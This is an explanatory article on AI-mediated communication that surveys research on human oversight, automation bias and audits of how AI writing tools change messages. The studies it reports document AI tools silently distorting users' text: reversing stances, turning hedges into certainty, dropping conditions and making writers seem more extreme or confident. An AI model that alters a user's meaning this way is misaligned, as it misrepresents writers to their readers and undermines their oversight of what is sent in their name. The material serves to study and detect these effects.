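# Keeping human oversight when AI mediates communication, and detecting its unintended effects on users

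## What AI-mediated communication is and what overseeing it requires

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system changes, adds to or produces messages on behalf of one of them. Examples include a phone that finishes its owner's sentences and a software agent that answers meeting requests while its owner sleeps. The writer is the person in whose name a message is sent, and the reader is the person who receives it. The operator is the company or institution that offers the AI tool and sets its instructions.

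*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication in which a computational agent works for a communicator "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach some goal. The paper credits a colleague, Xiao Ma, with the term. Earlier research on email and chat had mostly treated the technology as a channel and assumed that the words in a message were the sender's own. When an AI system works towards a goal, someone other than the writer may have chosen that goal. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), Hancock wonders whether an agent that belongs to Google might have interests that conflict with the user's.

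The first tools for AI-mediated communication were spell-check and autocorrect. "Smart reply" systems, which engineers described in 2016, went further by suggesting a few short answers to an incoming message, such as "Sounds good!" *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) recounts how large language models extended the idea to longer messages that fit an ongoing exchange. Hancock and colleagues had proposed sorting these tools by how much of a message they change, the medium they work in, the goal they serve, how much autonomy they have, and whether they act for the sender or the receiver. Today's tools change far more of a message than smart reply does, and they have far more autonomy.

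Talking to a chatbot for oneself doesn't count as AI-mediated communication. Hancock and colleagues exclude assistants such as Siri and Alexa because these don't represent another person, and they exclude newsfeed ranking because including it would make the field too broad to study. Some uses are harder to classify. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people, nearly all in their twenties, who had asked an AI how to handle a quarrel or an awkward conversation and then chose their own words. They call this AI-guided communication. The other person may never see any of the AI's text, but the AI's interpretation of the quarrel may still reach them. A single agent can also do both kinds of work within one task, as *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) points out. It converses with its user, then drafts a pitch that the user sends to a journalist. The term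 "AI-mediated communication" therefore describes a way of using a tool better than it describes a type of product.

An invented email is the example throughout. Dana writes to her manager, "I can't take on the Friday report unless someone covers my client call." This looks curt, so she presses a button that makes text friendlier and gets, "Happy to help with the Friday report! It would be great if someone could cover my client call." She sends the new version, in which she agrees to help with the report and having someone cover her call is a wish instead of a condition.

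### What the AI does, and who can see the original

Dana could have caught the change, because she had both versions. That is not true of every use.

| What the AI does | An everyday case | Who can see the original |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests words | A phone offers "Sounds good!" under a friend's invitation | No full original exists; the writer sees all the options, the reader only the one sent |
| Rewrites | A mail program softens Dana's email | The writer has both versions; the reader gets the new one |
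| Drafts | A tenant types "ask for my deposit back" and gets a letter | The writer, but the original is only an instruction |
| Summarises | A parent reads a five-line digest of a class chat | The reader, by opening the chat; the other parents do not see the digest |
| Translates | A clinic and a patient text in two languages | Perhaps both, but each may be able to read only one version |
| Explains | An employee asks what a vague note from the boss means | The reader; the boss does not see the explanation |
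| Mediates | A tool merges flatmates' complaints into one proposal | Each person knows their own part; the tool may show the whole to nobody |
| Sends on its own | An agent moves a dental appointment by email | The user, if the agent keeps a log and the user opens it |

AI mediation can be designed to hide the original message. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system in which the AI paraphrases a dissenting group member's view and posts it as the AI's own opinion. This shields the dissenter from a more powerful majority, but nobody else in the group can tell whether the paraphrase is fair.

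The roles can also combine, as when one person's AI writes a message and another person's AI condenses it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case. A head of state gives an ambiguous instruction, and an AI assistant chooses the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant takes the resulting letter for an order, and the minister reads the lack of hedges in its summary as a sign of urgency. Each step is an ordinary misunderstanding. In conversation, people stop to repair such misunderstandings about once every 1.4 minutes, according to earlier research cited in the paper, but nothing in this chain prompts anyone to ask what was meant. The paper is a conceptual synthesis, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it does.

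### How many people use it

Estimates of how many people use AI to communicate depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026 YouGov asked 2,442 US adults about the AI features built into messaging apps, and 67% had used none in the past month. In the same period, 13% had used one to rewrite or edit a message and 13% to draft one from scratch, while 8% had used suggested replies, 7% translation and 7% thread summaries.

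Another polling firm, Verasight, asked about AI tools of any kind and got a much larger number. Its *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations*, a poll of 993 people from July and August 2025, found that 45% used AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* gives the 45% as a share of AI users, not all adults. Its *2026 Predictions Report* (2026) found that 64% of US adults had used AI in the past month, which would put the figure for all adults nearer 30%.

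Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but it did not separate writing from other tasks. All these figures are self-reported and come from the US. They also leave out readers, who may receive AI-written messages without having chosen to use any tool. In the Verasight report, 63% of adults were very or extremely concerned about the loss of human oversight in AI use.

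### Three separate failures

Anyone who has both texts can compare them and see that the meaning of Dana's email changed. The change can be far larger. *Stance Drift* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a sender agrees that "The use of AI should be abandoned", a model writes up the argument, and the receiver, also with a model's help, infers that the sender's position is "Disagree strongly".

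The tool may also change Dana. After some months she may write "happy to help" unprompted, or come to believe that she never minded the extra report. No single email would reveal this, so detecting it requires comparing users with people who did not use the tool. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a chatbot's writing help shifted both the opinions in the text and those of the people writing it.

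The manager is affected too, and now thinks that Dana has agreed and perhaps that she is more easygoing than she is. A reader can be misled even when the facts are unchanged, because people also judge a writer by tone. Research already partly separates effects on senders from effects on recipients. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) sorts most experiments into those on how AI changes senders' behaviour and those on how recipients judge a sender who used it.

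A tool can pass one test and fail another. If Dana reads the new version, decides that she doesn't mind after all and sends it, the message has changed but the manager still understands her position correctly. A check that only compares texts would raise a false alarm in this case, and it would miss a slow change in Dana.

### What an overseer needs

Human oversight of AI-mediated messages is a person's ability to see what the AI did, judge it, and change or stop it before it takes effect. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight is effective only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They developed these general conditions with high-risk systems in mind, such as software that ranks job applicants.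 For messages, the conditions come down to five practical needs.

The overseer needs access to the original. If the program overwrites Dana's draft, she can only compare the new text with her memory of it. The overseer also needs enough knowledge to judge the new text. Dana has that knowledge because nobody knows better what she meant, but someone who reads a translation from a language they don't speak lacks it, however carefully they read.

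Oversight also takes time. Chatbot companies tell users to check the output, and agents ask users to approve actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this makes the user and the overseer the same person. But Dana pressed the button to save effort, and checking takes effort. Sterz and colleagues warn of a similar role conflict when the person who should catch a system's unfairness also has to deliver results with it.

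An overseer also needs a reason to check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check AI output at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. People tend to overstate their good habits, though, and the reasons they gave are more informative than these totals. Some skip the check when the stakes are low or when they have come to trust the tool. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another 11% check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but the researchers note that this fails when errors are hard to spot. Dana's rewrite is fluent and friendly, so she may see nothing suspicious in it. Looking things up in other sources, the most common method in the survey, would not help her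 either, because those sources don't record what she meant.

Finally, the overseer needs the power to change the result. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to do something "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A review screen that opens after the email has been sent would be another example. For employees, the obstacle may lie outside the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as principles that overseers must know they may override the system, and that doing so must not hurt their careers when they are measured on throughput. For example, a support agent may be allowed to edit every AI draft, but doing so could reduce a bonus that depends on messages per hour.

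### Automation bias

Even a person who has all of this may approve the output without scrutiny because of automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues define as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to stay aware of this bias. The idea comes from aviation and similar settings, where the bias leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the system, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system failed to flag it.

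*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, measured how correct and incorrect decision support affected prescribing errors. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software. They also acted on false alerts.

A writing tool usually raises no alarms, so the two errors look a little different there. Dana commits the first if she accepts a false sentence, and the second if she doesn't notice that her condition is missing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules for AI in New York's courts, argues that omissions are the harder problem. A lawyer can check an invented citation against the record, but nothing in a draft points to a missing precedent, so the lawyer has to redo the work to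 find it. The argument is sound for text that an AI drafts from scratch, but weaker for a rewrite, because comparing it with the earlier version would show the missing words. Measurements of human reviewers don't clearly support the argument either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and plain errors at about the same rate, a quarter to a third of each.

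The largest experiment on this point described in the *International AI Safety Report* is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. They had planted the errors by hand. Participants caught 82% of the misspelled numbers and about 77% of the figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required knowing the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference, which suggests that incentives do not make up for missing knowledge. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors.

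The Safety Report also highlights that participants corrected less when they had to supply the right value themselves. The effect was small, and they made fewer needless corrections too. Their overall accuracy was no lower.

Remedies are less settled. Bengio and colleagues report that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, which would favour showing new users some of its mistakes. Beck and colleagues tested something close to this by making the first three figures all correct or all wrong, and found no effect on the seven that followed. The other remedy in the Safety Report is to get people to think slowly before they accept a suggestion. It has some support from Sterz and colleagues, who describe designs in which a person forms a judgement before seeing the system's output. A writer who drafts an email before asking for a rewrite has already done some of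 that thinking, but one who starts from a one-line instruction may first see the argument in the AI's words.

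## Measuring whether the AI changes what a message says

Dana's email is a single case. It can't show whether the tool usually drops conditions or did so once by accident. To find out, an operator or an outside auditor has to run many messages through the tool and score what comes out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts that people wrote without AI help. Texts from before 2022 are the safest choice.
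2. Run each text through the tool under the instructions it has in real use, including those that users never see. Do this several times, because the output varies.
3. Score the original and the edited text on the same scale. Call the scores x and y. The scorer, whether a person or a program, should not know which text is which.
4. Subtract to get y − x for each text.
5. Test whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain.

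The AI's exact instructions matter. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) traces a slant in X's post-explaining feature to one line of its instructions.

An operator who wants to audit live use has to store people's original drafts, because nobody can reconstruct them from the edited messages. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a simple classifier told AI-edited text from human text only 69.8% of the time. A specialised detector did so 93.1% of the time, but even a perfect one would show only that an AI had edited a message, not what the message originally said. Storing the drafts does reduce people's privacy.

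Suppose three employees write posts about a four-day week, and a scorer rates each post from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). After editing, the first post goes from 0.60 to 0.68, the second from 0.30 to 0.34 and the third from 0.45 to 0.54. The differences of +0.08, +0.04 and +0.09 average +0.07. The tool has a directional bias because it makes people sound keener on the four-day week than they are. With only three posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.14, so a real audit needs far more posts.

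If the tool moves one post by +0.08 and another by −0.08, the average change is zero and the test detects no bias, even though the tool has misrepresented both writers. An audit should therefore also report the average size of the changes regardless of direction, which here is 0.08.

A measure of how much the AI changes a message should use the plain difference between the scores before and after, because dividing by an original score close to zero turns a small change into a very large percentage. *CLEAR* (2025) measured how one model changed the sentiment of argumentative texts, as a percentage of each original's score. The mean change was +629% and the median −15%, although average sentiment fell only from 13.2% to 11.4%.

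### Bias in posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues ran this kind of audit on nine language models and 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They had the models turn one-sentence arguments from the web into posts and improve old Twitter posts, much as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years. They told each model to keep "the user's voice and meaning" and asked it, in separate requests, to improve the post, polish it and make it more engaging. Each model produced five versions per request, or 15 for every text.

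To score the texts, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic, each using a different embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. Each classifier gives a text a score from 0 to 1 based on whether it lies closer to the average of human texts labelled "in favour" or the average of those labelled "against". The final score is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers. Together, the classifiers put 90% of the human arguments and 87% of the human tweets on the correct side.

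Fifteen versions of one tweet are not fifteen independent pieces of evidence. The researchers dealt with this by fitting a mixed-effects model, which splits each difference into parts:

y − x = average bias + effect of the original stance + effect of this particular text + effect of this particular request + noise

The first term is the directional bias. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, it was clearly different from zero on all six Twitter topics. The model shifted posts against atheism and in favour of the other five topics, including feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, though the bias was too small to distinguish from zero for a few combinations of model and topic. Even a small bias could matter, because in the researchers' simulations it grew as people in a network influenced one another.

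Making everything more enthusiastic may partly explain why a tool favours both Clinton and Trump, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Gemma 3 12B turned arguments for the death penalty into posts, 22% of the posts came out against it, while fewer than 1% of the posts made from arguments against it came out in favour.

The main analysis leaves out such reversals because a user would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts them. But users might not notice a reversal, and reversals were common. By the classifiers' count, Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts in favour, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna did so with 19%. Some reversals occurred because the model failed to detect sarcasm. One person had mocked alarm about melting ice and added the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". The edited post sincerely called the ice loss alarming and ended with "#ClimateAction".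 Including the reversals did not change the overall findings.

An auditor cannot reliably predict the bias in a model's edits by asking the model for its views. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models write statements on each topic and compared the stance of these statements with the bias in the models' edits. The correlation was 0.41, so the statements account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. On atheism, the models wrote favourable statements but still edited posts against it.

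The classifiers may be causing part of the result. The researchers calibrated them on human writing, and if polished, upbeat prose happens to lie closer to the "in favour" examples, polishing alone will raise the score. Using five classifiers won't help if all five share this flaw. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes a similar effect in classifiers that guess an author's traits from a text. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often placed the same authors in older age groups, even though only the wording had changed.

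Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their method by adding a political leaning to Gemma 3 12B's instructions, in seven steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The measured bias moved as expected. For example, the bias in favour of abortion shrank and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative. They take this as evidence that the biases are real. The test does show that the scores respond to real slant, at least for the one model they tried. But it wouldn't reveal a constant error in every score, so a score of zero may not mean there is no bias. Settling that would take human raters, which the researchers list as future work. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gives some support to the claim that the biases are real, reporting that AI help made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions.

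### What people do when they revise the same text

Any revision changes a text, so it helps to know how much change is normal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses human revisions as the baseline. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and then wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' second drafts.

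The students made small revisions that moved the essays in many different directions, while the models made larger ones that mostly moved them in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60%, whereas people typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) similarly reports that people tend to make self-contained edits that preserve meaning, while models scatter their edits and often change the meaning.

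Abdulhai and colleagues claim that a model changes the meaning of a text even when it is told to correct only the grammar. In their example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude's grammar edit reads "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edited text keeps the conclusion that America is not ready but drops the "perhaps", and the reason it gives now supports the opposite conclusion.

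The average changes were smaller than the one in the example. The researchers measured how far each essay moved in an embedding model's space. With one such model, grammar edits moved the essays by only about 0.01 when the AI had not seen the expert's comments, and by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 when it had. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the instruction to fix only grammar. Some of the change in meaning may therefore come from the AI following the expert's comments. The "minimal edits" condition is also harder to interpret than its name suggests, because the prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which doesn't ask for minimal edits.

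But a small average distance doesn't prove that the meaning survived. Swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses an argument while leaving almost every word in place, and some models' embeddings barely change as a result. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used an embedding model called MiniLM to identify who wrote each test message. Randomly shuffling the words in the messages reduced its accuracy only from 38.5% to 36%. Abdulhai and colleagues used a version of MiniLM for many of their measurements. Reading a sample of the edits is slower than computing distances, but it is how one finds a sentence like Claude's.

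An auditor has no original to compare when a person types one line and receives a full essay. The auditor can instead compare people who have the tool with people who don't, as Abdulhai and colleagues also did. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with their essays as the other participants were.

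Participants were randomly assigned access to the AI, but they chose how heavily to use it. Only about half of the 55 used it heavily, and people with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the AI write. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the measured effect.

### Lost certainty

A rewrite can keep the writer's stance and still turn a guess into a fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures certainty separately from truth. Five models paraphrased or simplified sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared the certainty of each original and its rewrite without being told which was which. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. People find this judgement difficult, and the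 129 who checked a sample agreed with one another only weakly. The model's judgements were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were.

Certainty changed in 30% to 49% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and in up to 75% when the task was to present a finding as newspaper text. Most of the models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. Larger models were not reliably better. The changes can also build up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five in a row.

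The researchers then tried to fix the problem by telling the models to preserve certainty, in addition to giving them two other warnings. This roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed it. As with +0.08 and −0.08, the changes largely offset each other in the average, so someone who checked only the average would have concluded that the tool was fixed.

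These studies use AI models as scorers because human scoring is slow and expensive. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, November 2026) tested whether such scorers notice a change of certainty. It used 80 passages with one planted change in each, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". In one condition, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, an AI reworded everything around the altered sentence. Four AI judges then decided whether the new passage preserved the meaning of the old one, and any approval was an error because every passage contained a planted change.

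| AI judge | Wrongly approved: only the planted change | Wrongly approved: surrounding text reworded | Reworded, and the judge has a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judge approved the same altered sentence far more often when the surrounding text had also changed, as it normally does when a tool rewrites a whole message. Sometimes the judge found the change but dismissed it, as when DeepSeek approved a passage while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

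With the checklist, the judges checked each factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and cause. It helped a great deal, but part of the improvement might come from judges rejecting more of everything. GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 harmless versions in which only a heading had changed, and Kaliutau did not test the checklist on full rewrites that preserve the meaning. One person chose the planted changes, and 20 of 24 sampled rewrites seemed to contain a further shift that nobody had planted. Because Kaliutau made the changes on purpose, the experiment measures how well the checker works, not how often editing tools turn "roughly" into "exactly". The results of Belem and colleagues are evidence on the editing tools.

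### Lost personal style

A message can keep its stance, its facts and its hedges and still no longer sound like the person who sent it. Malik and Awan measure this with what they call the Idiolect Erasure Rate. An idiolect is one person's characteristic way of using language. They train a program to recognise authors by their writing and then compute:

erasure rate = accuracy on the original messages − accuracy on the rewritten messages

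The test used blog posts by 50 authors, work emails by 20 people from the Enron collection and news articles by 25 journalists, all written before generative AI. A small open model acted as the assistant and rewrote the texts for clarity and professionalism. A program designed to identify authors named the right blogger 81.5% of the time from the originals and 15% of the time from the rewrites. This drop of 66.5 percentage points is the erasure rate, which was 52.5 points for the emails. Rewrites by GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

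For news, the rate was only 1 point, but each journalist covered a fixed subject, so the program could still recognise them by topic even if their style had changed. A second method that looked only at function words, such as "the" and "of", did find a loss of style. The number therefore depends on the texts and the recognition program as much as on the assistant, so an operator should compare two assistants only on the same texts with the same program.

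Correcting only grammar and spelling did much less damage than a full rewrite. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice helped only a little, leaving most of the loss that the specialised program detected. More messages didn't solve the problem either. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten posts levelled off near 50%.

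The erasure rate measures recognition by a machine. Dana's manager, who knows her and her clients, might still recognise her message from its content, or might get used to her new style. Some writers, such as whistleblowers, may even want to be unrecognisable. The erasure rate also doesn't detect changes in meaning, so a rewrite that reversed every opinion in Dana's message but kept her usual style would score perfectly.

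### Choosing a measure

No single score covers stance, certainty, facts and style, so the choice depends on what a mistake by the tool would cost its users.

| Tool | What to measure first | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Improves posts on contested topics | Stance, as y − x | Lost facts; changes that cancel out |
| Rewrites work emails | Each promise, date, amount and condition, one by one | Tone |
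| Simplifies medical or scientific text | Certainty, sentence by sentence | Findings that the tool left out |
| Polishes personal letters or blog posts | Authorship recognition | Any change of meaning |
| Writes from a one-line request | Differences between people with and without the tool | What happened in any one message |
| Edits the same document again and again | Whether the original can be recovered | Edits that have no reverse |

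The method in the last row comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). A model makes a change, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category, and then tries to undo it. A perfect model would return the original document, so no human needs to write a correct answer for comparison. After 20 such steps, the best three of the 19 models tested in spring 2026 had lost a quarter of the content on average. The method suits conversions and perhaps translation, but it would not work for Dana's button because "make this friendlier" has no exact reverse.

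Their scoring method is also useful for email. It first breaks a document into its parts. For a recipe, these are the ingredients with their amounts, the steps and the tips, so 800 grams of butter instead of 200 counts as a serious error, while 0.2 kilos counts as no error. For Dana's email, the parts would be the task (the Friday report), her answer (no) and the condition (someone covers the client call). The friendly version gets the task right but the answer and the condition wrong, which a general similarity score could easily miss. General similarity scores and an AI judge captured at most a quarter of the variation in the errors that the researchers' method picked up.

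An auditor can test any measure before relying on it by planting errors, as Kaliutau does. The auditor could take a hundred real emails, remove an "unless" or a "not" from fifty of them, and have the tool reword the rest of each message. The auditor would then count how many of the fifty changes the scorer finds and how many of the other fifty emails it wrongly flags.

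## Testing whether writers correct the AI's changes before sending

Most writing tools leave the final check to the writer, who can edit or discard the AI's draft. If writers reliably undid the changes they didn't want, the slants the AI adds and the hedges it removes would rarely reach a reader. An audit that compares texts can't show whether writers do this, because it measures the tool's output before they edit or discard it.

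Testing whether writers correct the AI's changes requires two versions of a message from the same person. Dana first writes her email without help. The tool then produces its version, which she edits until it says what she means, and she picks the version she would rather send. Readers who don't know an AI was involved each see one version and rate, from 0 to 100, things like how willing she is to do the Friday report. If her own email gets an average rating of 20 and the AI version she approved gets 75, the tool has made her look 55 points more willing, and her approval did not prevent it. Any average difference that persists across many writers and readers is a distortion.

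### What writers changed and what they preferred

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether writers correct an AI's changes in the first of the five studies reported in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In June and July 2025, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own.

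The writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time. Most edits were small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited versions, where 1 means identical. That is roughly equivalent to changing five words in a 120-word paragraph. The writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, preferred their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. Of those who preferred the AI paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better.

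An edit rate of 23% doesn't by itself show that oversight is weak. If 20 of 100 drafts contain a mistake, a reviewer who corrects exactly those 20 has the same edit rate as one who changes a comma in 20 random drafts. Edits are easy to log, so operators may be tempted to present the edit rate as proof of human review. To interpret it, they also need to know how many drafts needed changing and whether the edits fixed them.

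People may make few changes to AI drafts even when their task is to find fault with an AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people probe a shopping chatbot for failures with help from other AI agents. The participants frequently accepted an agent's draft reports with little modification.

### How readers saw the writers

To find out whether the drafts had needed changing, Röttger and colleagues asked 10,017 other people to rate the paragraphs on 29 attributes, with about ten readers per paragraph. The main analysis left out cases where the writer preferred their own text, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI's version.

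Readers saw the writers differently on all 29 attributes, even though the writers had edited and approved the text. With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their political opinions (+4.5 points out of 100), more confident (+7.8) and more optimistic (+9.6), but less angry (−3.7). They also seemed more educated and richer. The odds that a reader put the writer in a higher bracket were 5.3 times as large for education and 4.4 times as large for income. For education, this would raise an even chance of placing a writer above a given level to about 84%.

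The writers found some of the changes acceptable. The researchers also asked them how much they agreed with statements such as "I am okay with AI writing assistance making my writing seem more relevant."

| With AI, the writer or text seems | Change in readers' ratings (0–100) | Writers' average acceptance (50 = ambivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
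| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The changes that writers found most acceptable tended to be the largest. But the AI also altered writers' apparent opinions, emotions and backgrounds, although writers generally disliked the idea of it doing so.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, such as how confident they were, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This supports calling the changes distortions. The comparison was needed because the test treats the writer's own paragraph as the standard, and a clumsy paragraph can also misrepresent its author. For example, someone with firm views who writes hesitantly might come across more accurately with AI help.

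It also made writers look more alike. Those whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Some of this gap is probably a statistical artefact, because a paragraph that a few readers happened to underrate will tend to look worse than its AI counterpart. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings, which doesn't have this problem, also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5.

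Average distortion was similar for all three models, between 8.6 and 8.8 points across the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale. It varied more with how much people wrote themselves. The average was 10.5 points when the AI received only a rating, 10.2 when it received bullet points, 6.0 when it had a full paragraph to "improve", and 4.8 when it had one to "rewrite".

### Three attempts to reduce the distortion

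The simplest remedy is to warn the writer. In the second study, 669 new writers did the same task, and most had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing and again before choosing. One version described changes writers dislike ("AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), another described changes they like, and a third described both. No version reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. With about 150 to 190 writers in each group, the study could have missed a shift of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

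Röttger and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept distorted text. The disclaimers described what AI tends to do but didn't point to a sentence in the writer's paragraph, so a person could believe the warning and still not see which words make them sound extreme. The result is stronger evidence against generic pop-ups than against telling writers what has changed in their own text. The disclaimers also concerned only how readers would see the writer, so they don't test warnings that a tool may shift the writer's own opinion.

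The third study, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, tested ways to fix the AI's output instead. It focused on how extreme the AI made writers seem, because writers had objected strongly to this. The AI always worked from bullet points, the condition in which the problem had been worst. Without any remedy, it made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

One remedy was a 113-word instruction that told the AI about this effect and asked it to preserve the writer's stance. The distortion with the instruction was 6.2 points, and the difference from the distortion without it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The instruction may have helped slightly, and another wording or a newer model might do better. But Belem and colleagues, and Malik and Awan, also found that instructions to preserve certainty and personal voice had limited effects.

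The other remedy, which the researchers call reranking, had the AI write ten drafts and showed the writer the one that seemed closest to their own stance. To choose it, the researchers trained two reward models, programs that learn from human ratings to predict how people will rate new text. One predicted where readers would place each AI draft on a scale from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. Each draft then received a penalty:

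penalty = weight × | (draft's distance from 50) − (own paragraph's distance from 50) |

The weight was 0.688 if the draft was more extreme than the writer's paragraph and 0.448 if it was milder, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. Suppose the predicted score for the writer's paragraph is 70, which is 20 points from neutral. Drafts at 85, 76 and 62 are 35, 26 and 12 points from neutral, so they differ from the paragraph by 15, 6 and 8 points. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives penalties of 10.3, 4.1 and 3.6. The writer sees the third draft, which has the lowest penalty but is a little too mild.

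The formula ignores which side of neutral a draft is on, so a draft at 30, which argues the opposite case, would get a penalty of zero. An AI that works from the writer's own reasons is less likely to produce such a draft, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models sometimes reverse a writer's position.

Reranking cut the average distortion by more than half, to 3.4 points. But the reward models' predictions were off by about 6 points for AI drafts and 9 for writers' own paragraphs. These errors are about as large as the distortion the models were meant to correct, so an individual writer can't count on an accurate draft.

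Reranking also made the AI less popular with writers, who preferred the AI paragraph 48.8% of the time with reranking and 58.9% without it. Reranking removed some of what they liked, including 27% of the gain in apparent confidence, 27% of the gain in clarity and 17% of the gain in apparent knowledge.

### Why wanted and unwanted changes move together

In the ratings, writers who seemed more extreme also seemed more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Suppose someone writes, "I suppose a sugar tax might help a bit, though I'm not sure it would be fair." An AI might turn this into "A sugar tax would improve public health." Removing the doubts makes the sentence shorter, clearer and more confident, but it also makes the writer look like a firm supporter of the tax.

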